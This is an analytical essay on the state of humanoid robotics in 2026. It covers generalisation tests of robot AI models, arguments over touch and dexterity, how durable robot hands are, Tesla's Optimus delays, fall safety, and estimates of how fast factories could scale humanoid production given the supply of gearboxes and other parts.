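Figure's text gives 9% for the model without Index training, but its counts come to 8.3%. The two models had the same design and training for the chores. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (ifanr 爱范儿, 2026) reports that the evaluation was blind and that no task tested made up more than 1.9% of the Index data. It also reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate Helix 02 had achieved at a single familiar site, using half as much data to adapt to the chores.

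A serious weakness of the comparison is that the model without Index training had no earlier training of any kind. Robot models are often built from a ready-made vision-language model, as Helix 02 was, and a competitor built that way might have scored well above 8%. The test therefore shows that training on Index video is much better than no earlier training, but not how much it adds to the usual approach.

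The strict marking also makes the robot look clumsier than it is. Suppose its chance of success is the same for every toy and doesn't depend on the others. To clear all 14 toys 40% of the time, it would need about a 94% chance of success with each one, since 0.937^14 is about 0.4. If that chance rose to 99%, it would clear the whole room 87% of the time. A modest gain in reliability could therefore greatly increase the number of chores it finishes.

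*Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (GeekPark (极客公园), 2026) reports that two competitors were unimpressed. Tony Zhao, co-founder of the household-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that Figure's robot failed almost half the time and wrote that useful work needs reliability as well as generalization. Sunday's own model had folded 778 of 785 garments. The tests aren't directly comparable, because Sunday's robot handled one garment per attempt and Figure's handled four towels. On the same assumption as for the toys, Figure's robot succeeded with about 89% of single towels, which is still below Sunday's 99% of garments.

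Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the motion-control company Synapticon, said the results proved that imitation learning can't generalize. He counts a system as generalizing only if it works in a new place every time, which seems too strict. Figure reported successes in all 30 homes, which would be hard to explain if the robot had only memorized its training sites. Ensslen's case is stronger if the failures come from situations unlike anything in the training data, because more data of the same kind might not fix them. A robot that has learned by imitation may keep repeating a movement that isn't working. The demonstration video shows a small counterexample, in which the robot missed an object and tried again from another angle, according to Zhidongxi (智东西), in *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The robot was also slow, taking more than five minutes over four towels.

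Figure's most ambitious claim is that robots will improve predictably as they are trained on more data. It trained four models on Index video, each on twice as much as the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with each doubling. Calculations from the first three models predicted the fourth's error almost exactly. Generalist, another robotics company, had reported a similar pattern in 2025 with its GEN-0 model.

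A reliable curve would let a company estimate how much another billion dollars' worth of data would improve its robots. But Figure's curve covers only three doublings, and it measures prediction error rather than finished chores. A small fall in error might lead to many more beds made, or hardly any. Index was growing quickly enough to test this soon. By late September it had over 115,000 weekly users and was receiving about 35 minutes of video a second, according to *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump In Robot Chore* (Koetsier, 2026).

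### New chores

A useful household robot would also have to do chores that nobody had prepared it for. In 2025, Benjie Holson, who spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots project, proposed a "Humanoid Olympics" of difficult household tasks. He had been disappointed by that year's robot games in Beijing, which included football and boxing. According to Scientific American, his tasks included wiping peanut butter off the robot's own hand, folding a T-shirt that starts inside out, and using a bag to pick up after a dog.

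Holson thought the tasks were beyond the robots of the time. Binder notes in his series on the industrial explosion that Physical Intelligence demonstrated most of them within a few months, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Holson then published a harder set, which no robot had completed when Binder wrote in July 2026.

The company made this strikingly fast progress by fine-tuning its model, which means giving it extra training for particular tasks. The demonstrations are good evidence that simple hardware can do the jobs and that a model can learn them quickly, but they don't show that a robot could handle a jar of peanut butter the first time it encountered one.

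Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (April 2026) reports some progress on tasks the model wasn't prepared for. The company says the model performs as well as versions fine-tuned for particular jobs and can follow instructions for tasks that weren't in its training data. It used unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and it got a new type of robot to fold laundry although no data existed of that robot folding anything. The company calls these the first signs that a model can recombine skills from different tasks. If this ability grows, developers won't need separate demonstrations for every combination of robot and chore, which would do more to close the data gap than recording more demonstrations of towel folding.

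Long tasks are also difficult, since a robot cleaning a kitchen has to remember which cupboards it has already wiped. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence gave its models short-term and long-term memory for tasks lasting more than ten minutes.

### Would an AI that can do all remote work be able to run robots?

Binder thinks AGI will largely solve the problem of controlling robots, because an AI that can do all remote work would already need real-time control and physical prediction. He expects such an AI to learn to operate most machines much as a person does, who becomes passable within hours of being given the controls and proficient within months.

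But little remote work demands quick reactions. A programmer or a lawyer can pause for ten seconds without losing anything, and even an animator can redo a scene. The remote jobs that do need quick reactions, such as flying a drone, are a small part of the economy. An AI could therefore do nearly all remote work while its reactions were still slow.

A related objection is that nobody learns fast reflexes or a sense of touch from text. A plumber can describe how to tighten a fitting, but the description leaves out most of what the plumber's hand does in the last quarter-turn. Brooks similarly argues that human dexterity depends on touch, and that today's humanoids won't learn dexterity because current training methods aren't designed to reproduce that sense.

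Binder accepts that large models are too slow for quick, fine control, but he doesn't think they have to provide it. They can direct a faster network, as the larger part of Helix does, or engineers may find ways to run them much faster. He points out that most hand skills consist of very short actions. A grasp takes a second or two, so robots can practise it a huge number of times. A thousand arms that each made one attempt every ten seconds would make 8.6 million attempts a day. He also notes that people with numbed fingertips become clumsy but can still pick things up and hold them.

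He also argues that remote engineers and managers, like people who do physical work, rely on plenty of unwritten know-how, so an AI that had mastered all remote work would already be good at acquiring it.

The reply about speed is convincing, since robots already work this way. The reply about practice depends on whether the grasps are simulated or real. Simulated grasps have the problem Goldberg describes, and real ones need thousands of arms, objects to pick up and a way to put everything back. But improving a simulator is mostly programming and physics, which an AGI could do by definition. It would still need measurements from real materials to check its work.

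Apple's test supports Binder for slow tasks, since general models succeeded in nearly all of its trials. GeekPark reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 has changed what some roboticists expect from generalization. The model wasn't especially fast or steady at controlling robots, but it could attempt an unfamiliar task, detect its mistakes and correct them. Models trained by imitation are often weak at this, and a household robot would need to do it throughout the day.

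Binder's argument is stronger as a claim about how quickly AGI would learn to control robots than as a claim about what it could do on its first day. An AI that could do all remote work could also do most of a robotics engineer's job, including choosing the data, training the fast networks and working out why a robot keeps dropping things. It might learn to stack boxes or load a machine within days. Jobs that depend on quick reactions or on feel would take longer, because the AI would need practice on real robots, and physical tasks such as tightening a pipe can only be done so fast.

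## Are today's robot bodies good enough?

Today's robot bodies are good enough for light housework and much of the routine handling in factories, though they work slowly. The weakest part is the hand. Hands with many joints often wear out within a few months of factory work, and none has a sense of touch close to a person's. Legs and batteries are smaller problems, because a robot arm can be bolted to the floor and plugged into the mains.

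### Bad brains or bad bodies

Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful yet. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee discuss whether to blame the robots' bodies or their brains. Cotra, who works at METR, leans towards blaming the brains, as she does for self-driving cars. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, thinks the bodies are also far from ready. He points to their hands, energy use, reliability and repair costs.

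The answer affects how long the delay will be. If today's bodies are good enough, better AI could make existing robots useful almost at once. Otherwise, engineers would still have to design better bodies, and factories would have to build them.

Teleoperation helps to separate the limits of a robot's body from those of its software, because a human controls the robot instead. Binder cites a Wall Street Journal trial of NEO, a household humanoid made by the company 1X. An operator in a virtual-reality headset had it load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. NEO's body can therefore do these jobs, so if NEO can't do them alone, the problem is its software.

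A failure under teleoperation is harder to interpret because the controls are clumsy. Holson, who proposed the Humanoid Olympics, notes that operators usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrists or anything its fingers touch. They can do little with the fingers except open and close them, and he guesses that the operators' precision is one to three centimetres. An operator using such controls would probably fail to thread a needle even if the robot's hand were perfect.

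Teleoperation therefore sets a lower limit on what a body can do. For light work the limit is fairly high, since operators have used simple grippers for a wide range of household and tabletop tasks. Binder finds few examples of robots using tools or applying much force, and he isn't sure whether that's because the machines can't do it or because researchers haven't been interested. A successful trial also doesn't show how quickly a body wears out, since a hand that folds one shirt perfectly might break after a thousand.

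A company has little reason to build a stronger or more precise robot body than its software can use, so some of the weakness in today's bodies may result from the limits of that software.

### The case for touch

*Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, September 2025) is the best-known argument that robots' bodies and training both fall short. Brooks has built robots for decades, and a company he founded sold thousands of them to factories. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" that humanoids will be able to do people's manual jobs within decades, as well as people do and more cheaply.

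In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match out of a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled in the box, failed to pick up a match from the table, and took four times as long to light one. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, which lets a person tighten their grip in time. Muscles and tendons also sense force.

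Videos of people at work don't record touch, so even a lot of video may not be enough to solve dexterity. Enough data did eventually solve speech recognition, image labelling and language, but Brooks argues that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech recognition, for example, drew on decades of work by telephone engineers, who had found out which parts of a sound a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

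Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. The usual training teaches a robot to choose its next action from what its sensors detect now. He thinks people often follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, which would require a different kind of learning.

The match experiment is good evidence that touch matters, but the woman still lit the match with numb fingertips, though it took her longer. A robot might do worse, since she could feel with the rest of her hand and had a lifetime of practice. But a robot that took four times as long as a person and worked around the clock would still do six hours' worth of human work a day. When a reader raised a similar point, Brooks replied that his argument wasn't about speed. He thinks current methods won't teach robots the tasks at all.

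Later results count somewhat against him. He used Holson's household challenges to illustrate the dexterity robots lacked, and Physical Intelligence's robots have now done most of them. But many chores barely test his claim about touch. Holson explains that folding towels takes little force and no feeling in the fingers, and that an error of a few centimetres does no harm.

A better test would be finding one shirt in a crammed gym bag without looking, an example from Scientific American. A reader told Brooks about a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks praised her independence but replied that nobody without touch could reach into a bag, recognise several unseen objects and pull out the right one. He added that factory work and nursing demand much more of the hands than her job does.

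### Working without good hands

Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one, but he thinks this hardly matters for industrial production. He argues that people could still do most tasks in mittens or with only two fingers, though slowly and awkwardly.

He has better evidence from people who use split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable. These users farm, weld and do construction work with almost no sense of touch in the hook. Some people with permanently numb fingertips also learn to guide their hands by sight.

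A hook user does feel some force through the cable, and has a human brain to plan around the hook's limits. The second difference doesn't weaken Binder's argument, because he asks what robots could do if an AI as capable as a person controlled them. But we can learn little from the comparison about robots running on today's software.

Machines also don't have to hold tools as people do, because engineers can mount a welding torch or a screwdriver directly on an arm. Automatic screwdriving stations have a crude substitute for touch, since they can detect a crossed thread from the resistance to turning. A person usually still feeds in and positions the parts, but that takes less skill than driving the screw.

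Workplaces can change too. Binder suggests self-aligning connectors and swappable modules for new factories. For jobs that need a hard push, he proposes clamping the robot to a heavy weight on wheels. A person braced against something firm can push about three times harder than one standing free, and a robot could get the same benefit.

Binder concedes that some work would remain difficult. Cables are hard to route because they have no fixed shape and almost every wiring harness is different. Laboratory robots are only beginning to fit single wires into clamps. Other materials that bend or stretch cause similar trouble. An AI might learn to predict how they move, but the gripper would still need something like the human reflex of closing on contact. He expects work done by feel in confined spaces, such as plugging in a connector behind a flange, to lag longest.

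Brooks and Binder disagree less than they seem to. Brooks rejects the claim that a humanoid can replace any manual worker with nothing else changed, whereas Binder assumes engineers can choose the robot's body and rearrange the workplace. Brooks also expects plenty of useful robots within fifteen years. He predicts that many will have wheels, two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and that people will still call them humanoids.

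Binder and Brooks still differ over how far intelligence can make up for a robot's lack of touch sensing. I find Binder more convincing about new factories, where someone can redesign the awkward jobs. I find Brooks more convincing about nursing and repairing old equipment, where much of the work can't be redesigned.

### Hands that wear out

Robot hands with touch sensors exist, but they are expensive and don't last long. Zhang Zhengtao, chair of the Chinese hand maker Zhongke Huisi, told the *National Business Daily* in August 2026 that a hand with many joints and a sense of touch costs from over 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000) to several hundred thousand. He said it lasts between a few weeks and three months in continuous industrial work.

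His company sells a remedy, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but others report similar failures. Time Weekly's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026) cites a report that Tesla's robot hands cost over $6,000 each and lasted six weeks when the robots were training to sort parcels. Peng (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板*, interviewed a manager whose company found that some hands from Inspire Robots, a leading supplier, broke after lifting five kilograms about 50 times. The supplier called this an isolated case. The manager was fairly forgiving because a pair cost less than 10,000 yuan, but he thinks hands for industry should last at least 10,000 uses.

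| Hand | Use | Reported life |
|---|---|---|
| Some Inspire Robots hands | Lifting 5 kg at a customer | About 50 lifts |
| Inspire Robots hands | Maker's own tests under load | Up to 1 million cycles |
| Leading makers' simpler hands | Warehouse picking | 300,000 to 500,000 grasps |
| Tesla's hand | Training to sort parcels | 6 weeks |
| Many-jointed hands with touch | Continuous industrial work | A few weeks to 3 months |

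A warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day, according to Dong Qinpeng of the warehouse-robot company Geek+. At that rate, a hand rated for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps would last 30 to 62 days.

Hands wear out quickly because designers have to fit so much into them. Zhang describes hands that can move in 20 to 30 independent ways, with motors, sensors and often artificial tendons packed into a very small space. Making the parts stronger adds weight, and leaving some out makes the hand less capable. In an IEEE Spectrum article quoted by Lee (2026) in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, Alberto Rodriguez of the robot maker Boston Dynamics calls hands "a ruthless design trade-off". The article concludes that hands that fit everything into a human-sized shape are fragile, expensive or both, and for now are useful only for research and demonstrations.

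Some companies have therefore given up on copying the human hand. Boston Dynamics gave its Atlas humanoid three fingers and a thumb. Geek+ chose three fingers, which leave more room for durable motors and wiring. Dong says that two-fingered grippers have almost no problem with wear, but they can't pick up everything in a warehouse that stocks a million different products.

A robot hand's short life would matter less if repairs were cheap. Zhang's company has announced a hand whose tendons can be replaced in three minutes at almost no cost. Competition between Chinese suppliers is also bringing prices down. But Wang (2026) reports in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that nobody has yet shown that hands with several fingers can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost.

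Models that control better hands would also need data to learn from. Zhang says that public collections contain about a million recordings of whole robots at work but only tens of thousands of real recordings of fine work by many-jointed hands. He thinks a model should learn from data recorded with the same design of hand that it will control. If so, developers can't collect the right data until they have a good hand, and they may have to collect much of it again when they change the design.

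### Why Tesla put off Optimus

Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has problems with both its AI and its body. On the company's third-quarter earnings call on 21 October 2026, Elon Musk said that deliveries to other companies would start around the end of 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk wanted to fix the AI, the electromechanical design and the reliability first. For example, Tesla has to make sure that the robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.

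An Optimus engineer on the call said that the hand is one of the hardest pieces of hardware and that the custom gears might not be reliable enough. Musk explained that the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant wear, and that they can't heal as human skin does. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (Yi, 2026) reports that most of the rest of the electromechanical design is becoming stable. Tesla still has a lot of software work to do before the robot is really useful at open-ended tasks, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (Hu, 2026).

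Tesla has struggled for some time with the hands of its Optimus robot. Sun (2025) cites a report that the company cut its 2025 production target from at least 5,000 robots to 2,000. It then dropped that target too, after staff warned that the robots would not be very useful because of problems with their hands. In early 2026 Musk said that Optimus had done only a few simple tasks in Tesla's factories, according to heise's *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is not productive*.

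I take the technical reasons seriously because Tesla gains nothing by admitting to them. I trust the new date less, given the missed targets. Musk repeated it in December 2026 without saying how many robots to expect (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). Other companies seem to have the same difficulties, since Lambert thinks every humanoid maker faces the same three problems.

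### Running for a week, a shift or an hour

Some robots already work for days without a break. AgiBot's G2 ran for 140 hours on an electronics production line and succeeded 99.9% of the time, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*. The line was in a tablet factory in the Chinese city of Nanchang, where eight of the robots loaded, unloaded and moved materials to within a millimetre in June 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Before that, Peng reports, AgiBot had arrived in December 2025 expecting an easy start, then found and fixed dozens of problems.

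A run of 140 hours is too short to reveal much about wear. A hand that broke after six weeks of non-stop work, or about 1,000 hours, could have passed the same test seven times. If a robot completed one operation every 30 seconds, a 99.9% success rate would still leave about three failures a day for people to deal with.

Digit humanoids, made by Agility Robotics, have worked a combined 65,000-plus hours at customers' sites. But that total doesn't show how often they broke down. A hundred robots running for 650 hours each would reach 65,000 hours even if each stopped once a day. The average time between failures would be much more informative, but most makers publish no reliability data, according to Live in the Future. The site names Xiaomi as an exception, with a success rate of 90.2%.

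Batteries limit how long a humanoid can work at a stretch. *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026) puts the running time at two to four hours, compared with industrial shifts of eight to twelve. In a factory this is mainly a nuisance, since the robots can take turns to charge. The Walker S2, made by the Chinese company UBTECH, can change its own battery. Short running times are a bigger problem on a farm or a remote building site, and a larger battery would make a walking robot heavier.

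### The danger of falling

Brooks advises keeping three metres away from full-size walking robots because of how they balance. When one starts to tip, strong motors put a lot of energy into its stiff legs to keep it upright. If it falls anyway, the legs can swing fast and hit someone hard.

People feel safe near half-size humanoids, but the danger grows much faster than the height. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions has 2³ = 8 times the mass, and Brooks calculates that its motors must therefore supply eight times the energy. If it falls, it releases 2⁴ = 16 times the energy, because its weight also drops twice as far.

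Cutting the power isn't a safe way to stop a walking robot, because the robot may fall over. Brooks notes that wheeled robots are safer in this respect. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that Digit had to work in partly separated areas when Amazon tried it in warehouses. The report recommends several layers of protection, including sensors that detect people nearby, springy limbs and limits on force. Until such measures work, walking humanoids will be hard to use in the shared spaces their shape is supposed to suit.

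### When a human shape is worth the cost

Loading parts into a machine shows what different robot shapes can offer. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* reports that two of Figure's humanoids placed 90,000 pieces of sheet metal in a fixture at BMW during more than 1,250 hours of work, or about 72 parts per logged hour. AgiBot's G2, which has arms on a wheeled base, did similar work with tablets. The parts are too different to compare the robots' speeds, but the table shows what each shape would offer in the BMW job.

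| | Fixed arm | Arms on a wheeled base | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it can work | One station | Several stations on a flat floor | Also up steps and over obstacles |
| Power | Mains cable | Battery, with room for a large one | Battery, limited by weight |
| If the power fails | Stops where it is | Usually stops where it is | May fall |
| Changes to the workplace | Parts must arrive within reach | Smooth floors and room to turn | Fewest |

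A fixed arm is the best choice if the metal always arrives at the same place, but wheels are useful if the robot has to serve several machines. Legs add little on a flat factory floor, and a robot on legs can fall. Timothy Lee argues that for most tasks a simpler robot can already do 90% of the work and is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair. A person can do the rest, such as setting a box of parts beside the robot.

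The best argument for humanoids is that one design could do many jobs. Figure's chief executive contrasts a single humanoid that can do millions of tasks with millions of different robots that each do one. A company could make the single design in larger numbers, and it could train the robot on videos of people because the robot's body moves in similar ways to theirs. Light humanoids can be relatively inexpensive. The Chinese company Unitree lists its G1 at $13,500, and NEO costs $20,000. Blake estimates that an industrial humanoid costs between $30,000 and $150,000 to make.

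Legs are worth paying for when they cost less than changing the building. Suppose, with invented numbers, that legs add $50,000 to a robot's lifetime cost, and that replacing a site's steps with ramps costs $200,000. If ten robots share the site, the ramps cost $20,000 per robot, so wheels are cheaper. If the site needs only one robot, legs save $150,000. Legs therefore make the most sense in places like old plants full of stairs and ladders, where a few robots would each do many different jobs.

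Designers can choose a robot's hands separately from how it moves, so a walking robot can have simple grippers and a wheeled one can have human-like hands with five fingers. Lee has doubts about today's humanoids, but he thinks cheap and reliable ones with poor hands could still do most tasks, even if people had to fit the world's machines with bigger knobs.

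## How fast could the world build robots?

If good control software arrived at the end of 2027, factories could probably be making between 1.5 million and 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, up from about 16,000 in 2025. This estimate comes from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. It assumes almost unlimited demand and factories run by ordinary human engineers, managers and workers. Output would then depend mainly on how quickly companies could equip factories and on the supply of a few precision parts, above all the gearboxes in the joints. The estimate leaves out any help from robots in building more robots.

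### What factories make now

The world already makes about 50 million robots a year, but most of them are vacuum cleaners and drones.

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
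| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |

Production of the newest types of robot is growing fastest, partly because it started from so little. Going from a few hundred humanoids a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. If the humanoid trend continued until 2031, factories would make about 75 million that year, a figure Denain and Rivière consider very speculative. Most people who buy humanoids today want them for research or publicity, so current sales are a poor guide to how many employers would order if the robots could do useful work.

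The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, because customers buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers sell basic models for about $1,600, over 90% less than Boston Dynamics charges for its own. Growth can also pick up again in older industries. Sales of robot arms had long been flat before China's manufacturing boom made them grow again in the 2010s.

A small difference in doubling time has a large effect on the date. Going from 16,000 humanoids a year to 10 million takes

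log₂(10,000,000 / 16,000) = log₂(625) ≈ 9.3 doublings

This would take 4.6 years, until about 2030, at the humanoids' recent pace of six months per doubling, or 7.7 years, until about 2033, at the four-legged robots' pace of ten months.

### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Humanoid production has kept growing quickly so far. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The third quarter alone matched the whole of 2025, for which Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installations. If the fourth quarter only equals the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, which means a doubling time of just under seven months.

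Growth within 2026 looks a little slower. Shipments averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half, so the rise to 16,000 in the third quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months. Denain and Rivière assumed that the doubling time would lengthen to nine months and that output would reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. Production has to double only about every ten months to reach that level from the third quarter's rate of 64,000 a year.

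Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots have shipped. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three different totals for the first half of 2026, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a fourth, from the research firm IDC.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
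| Counterpoint | more than 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | more than 30,000 |

Such differences arise partly because firms count different things. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China covers only sales to outside customers, excluding prototypes, trials and robots that makers keep, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Tesla has kept most of its robots, so its total depends heavily on whether those are counted. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of installations in 2025, or almost 800 robots. The research firm Omdia put Tesla's shipments at a few hundred or less, and the world total at just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026). Totals may also depend on which robot shapes are included. Counterpoint Research (2026) discusses AgiBot's wheeled G2 in its report on humanoids.

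These disagreements hardly affect the forecasts, because the highest count in the table is about 1.6 times the lowest, which is only four months' growth at a doubling time of six months. The firms also agree that shipments are rising very quickly. IDC found a 5.3-fold rise over a year earlier, and TechNode (2026) reports a 3.7-fold rise, from roughly 5,100 to 19,100.

More importantly, few of these robots do a worker's job. Robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). In April, IDC (2026) reported that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guiding visitors. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments in the first half of the year, but "commercial" could include robots that greet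 shoppers. The shipments are good evidence that factories can build tens of thousands of humanoids, but much weaker evidence of demand for robot labour.

### What happened when demand jumped in the past

Robots that could do most manual jobs would cause a demand shock, a sudden jump in how many robots people want to buy. Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how production might respond. The table shows each year's output as a multiple of the previous year's, before and after the shock. The last column divides the figure after the shock by the figure before it.

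| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

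In the cases considered most comparable, the speed-up was between 1.4 and 2.2. For example, a doubling time of ten months for four-legged robots means that output multiplies by 2.3 each year. Multiplying that factor by the speed-up gives 3.2 to 5.1, or a doubling every five to seven months.

For humanoids, the same method gives 10 million to 30 million a year by the end of 2030, starting from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027. The lower figure requires output to multiply by about 3.7 each year, which is slower growth than US tank production achieved during the war. The upper figure requires output to multiply by about 5.3 each year, which is faster than anything in the table and therefore seems too optimistic for factories under ordinary human management.

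Robots could attract far more money than tanks did, because employers almost everywhere would buy a machine that could replace a worker cheaply. But robot companies can't order entire industries to switch products, as wartime governments could. Even with huge sums from the US government, the synthetic rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Ukraine's drone makers, whose product was easier to build, started in small workshops and were soon part of an industry making over two million drones a year. Humanoid makers probably couldn't start that way, because a humanoid has many more precision parts than a drone.

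### Building a factory or converting one

With unlimited money, a company in China could probably build a factory from bare ground and produce its first robots in six to nine months, although ten to twelve months is more usual for a factory there. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. Similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. Besides the construction work, engineers have to install and test precise machinery, develop the production process and train the staff.

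Western companies can save time by converting a car plant. Ford switched its three-million-square-foot Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Denain and Rivière estimate that a full conversion in the US takes six to ten months. Conversion saves less time in China, where a new plant can be built just as fast.

One estimate of the factory space humanoids need is based on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where Agility Robotics wants to make 10,000 robots a year. The estimate assumes that the plant reaches 60% of its target, which would be about 0.09 robots per square foot per year. Car factories make about 0.1 cars, so a humanoid needs about as much factory space as a car.

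At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. That would be a large project, but not an extraordinary one for a world that makes 90 million cars a year. But RoboFab was making only 150 to 500 robots a year at the time of the estimate, far below its target. If other plants fell similarly short, the world would need many more of them.

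### Gearboxes and other precise parts

A robot's joint needs a reducer, a precise gearbox between the motor and the limb. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 would slow a motor from 3,000 turns a minute to 30 and, apart from friction, multiply its turning force by 100. A small motor can then lift a heavy leg. Most humanoids contain 20 to 40 reducers.

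There are three main types. Planetary reducers suit joints that carry a lot of weight, such as those in the thighs. Cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and strain wave reducers are compact enough for wrists and fingers. Dividing the world's yearly output of each type by the number in one robot gives the most robots that today's supply could support:

- planetary: 3 million / 6 = 500,000 robots
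- cycloidal: 2 million / 4 = 500,000 robots
- strain wave: 12 million / 12 = 1 million robots

The first two types therefore limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. This assumes a fairly simple robot without very dexterous hands. A design that needed three times as many planetary reducers would lower the limit to about 167,000 (3 million / 18).

Better hands could greatly increase the number of reducers in each robot, mostly in the fingers. Denain and Rivière report that the current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and they think the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if other makers follow Tesla. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the rest, so existing suppliers may not have the right equipment to make them. This problem would be less serious in warehouses and light manufacturing, where robots can do a lot with simple grippers.

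Reducers run short first, and other parts follow. The next table shows how many humanoids the current supply of each part could support, and how much that supply would have to grow to build 10 million robots a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year from today's supply | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
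| Torque sensors, which measure turning force | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint angles | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | 7 times |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 3 times |
| Servo motors | about 4.5 million | 2 times |

These limits assume that robot makers could buy the world's entire supply of each part, which other industries also need. But the supply of some parts is probably larger than the table shows, because public data on them is scarce. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring would not limit production. Building a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the cameras made today.

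Reducer production can grow a lot. The parts need to be accurate to within micrometres, but the factories don't need the clean rooms that chip plants do. Chinese manufacturers are investing heavily and accepting lower profits than the established Japanese firms. They also work close to their suppliers and customers, so they can improve a design quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. If demand surged suddenly, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year.

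Magnets could also limit production, and the Epoch report doesn't cover them. Compact, powerful motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes most of the world's supply. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Musk told investors that month that the controls had affected Optimus. Export controls would probably change where companies build robots more than how many the world could make. According to TechNode, Chinese companies shipped over 97% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, and they can buy magnets at home. But a country trying to build millions of robots without Chinese magnets would have a serious supply problem.

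Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) describes investments to secure key materials and components in each region as trade becomes more uncertain. But Tesla still seems to need China, since *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) describes the company's interest in Chinese suppliers for mass production. On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call (Tesla, 2026), Musk said the company wouldn't have enough AI chips to scale up Optimus unless it built its own chip plant.

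### Tesla's line for a million robots a year

Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, is an early test of how quickly a car plant can switch to making humanoids. Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X there in early May 2026 and converted the line to Optimus, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). It designed the new line to make a million robots a year. By 21 October, less than six months after the last cars, Tesla had announced the start of production. That conversion time is slightly shorter than Epoch's range.

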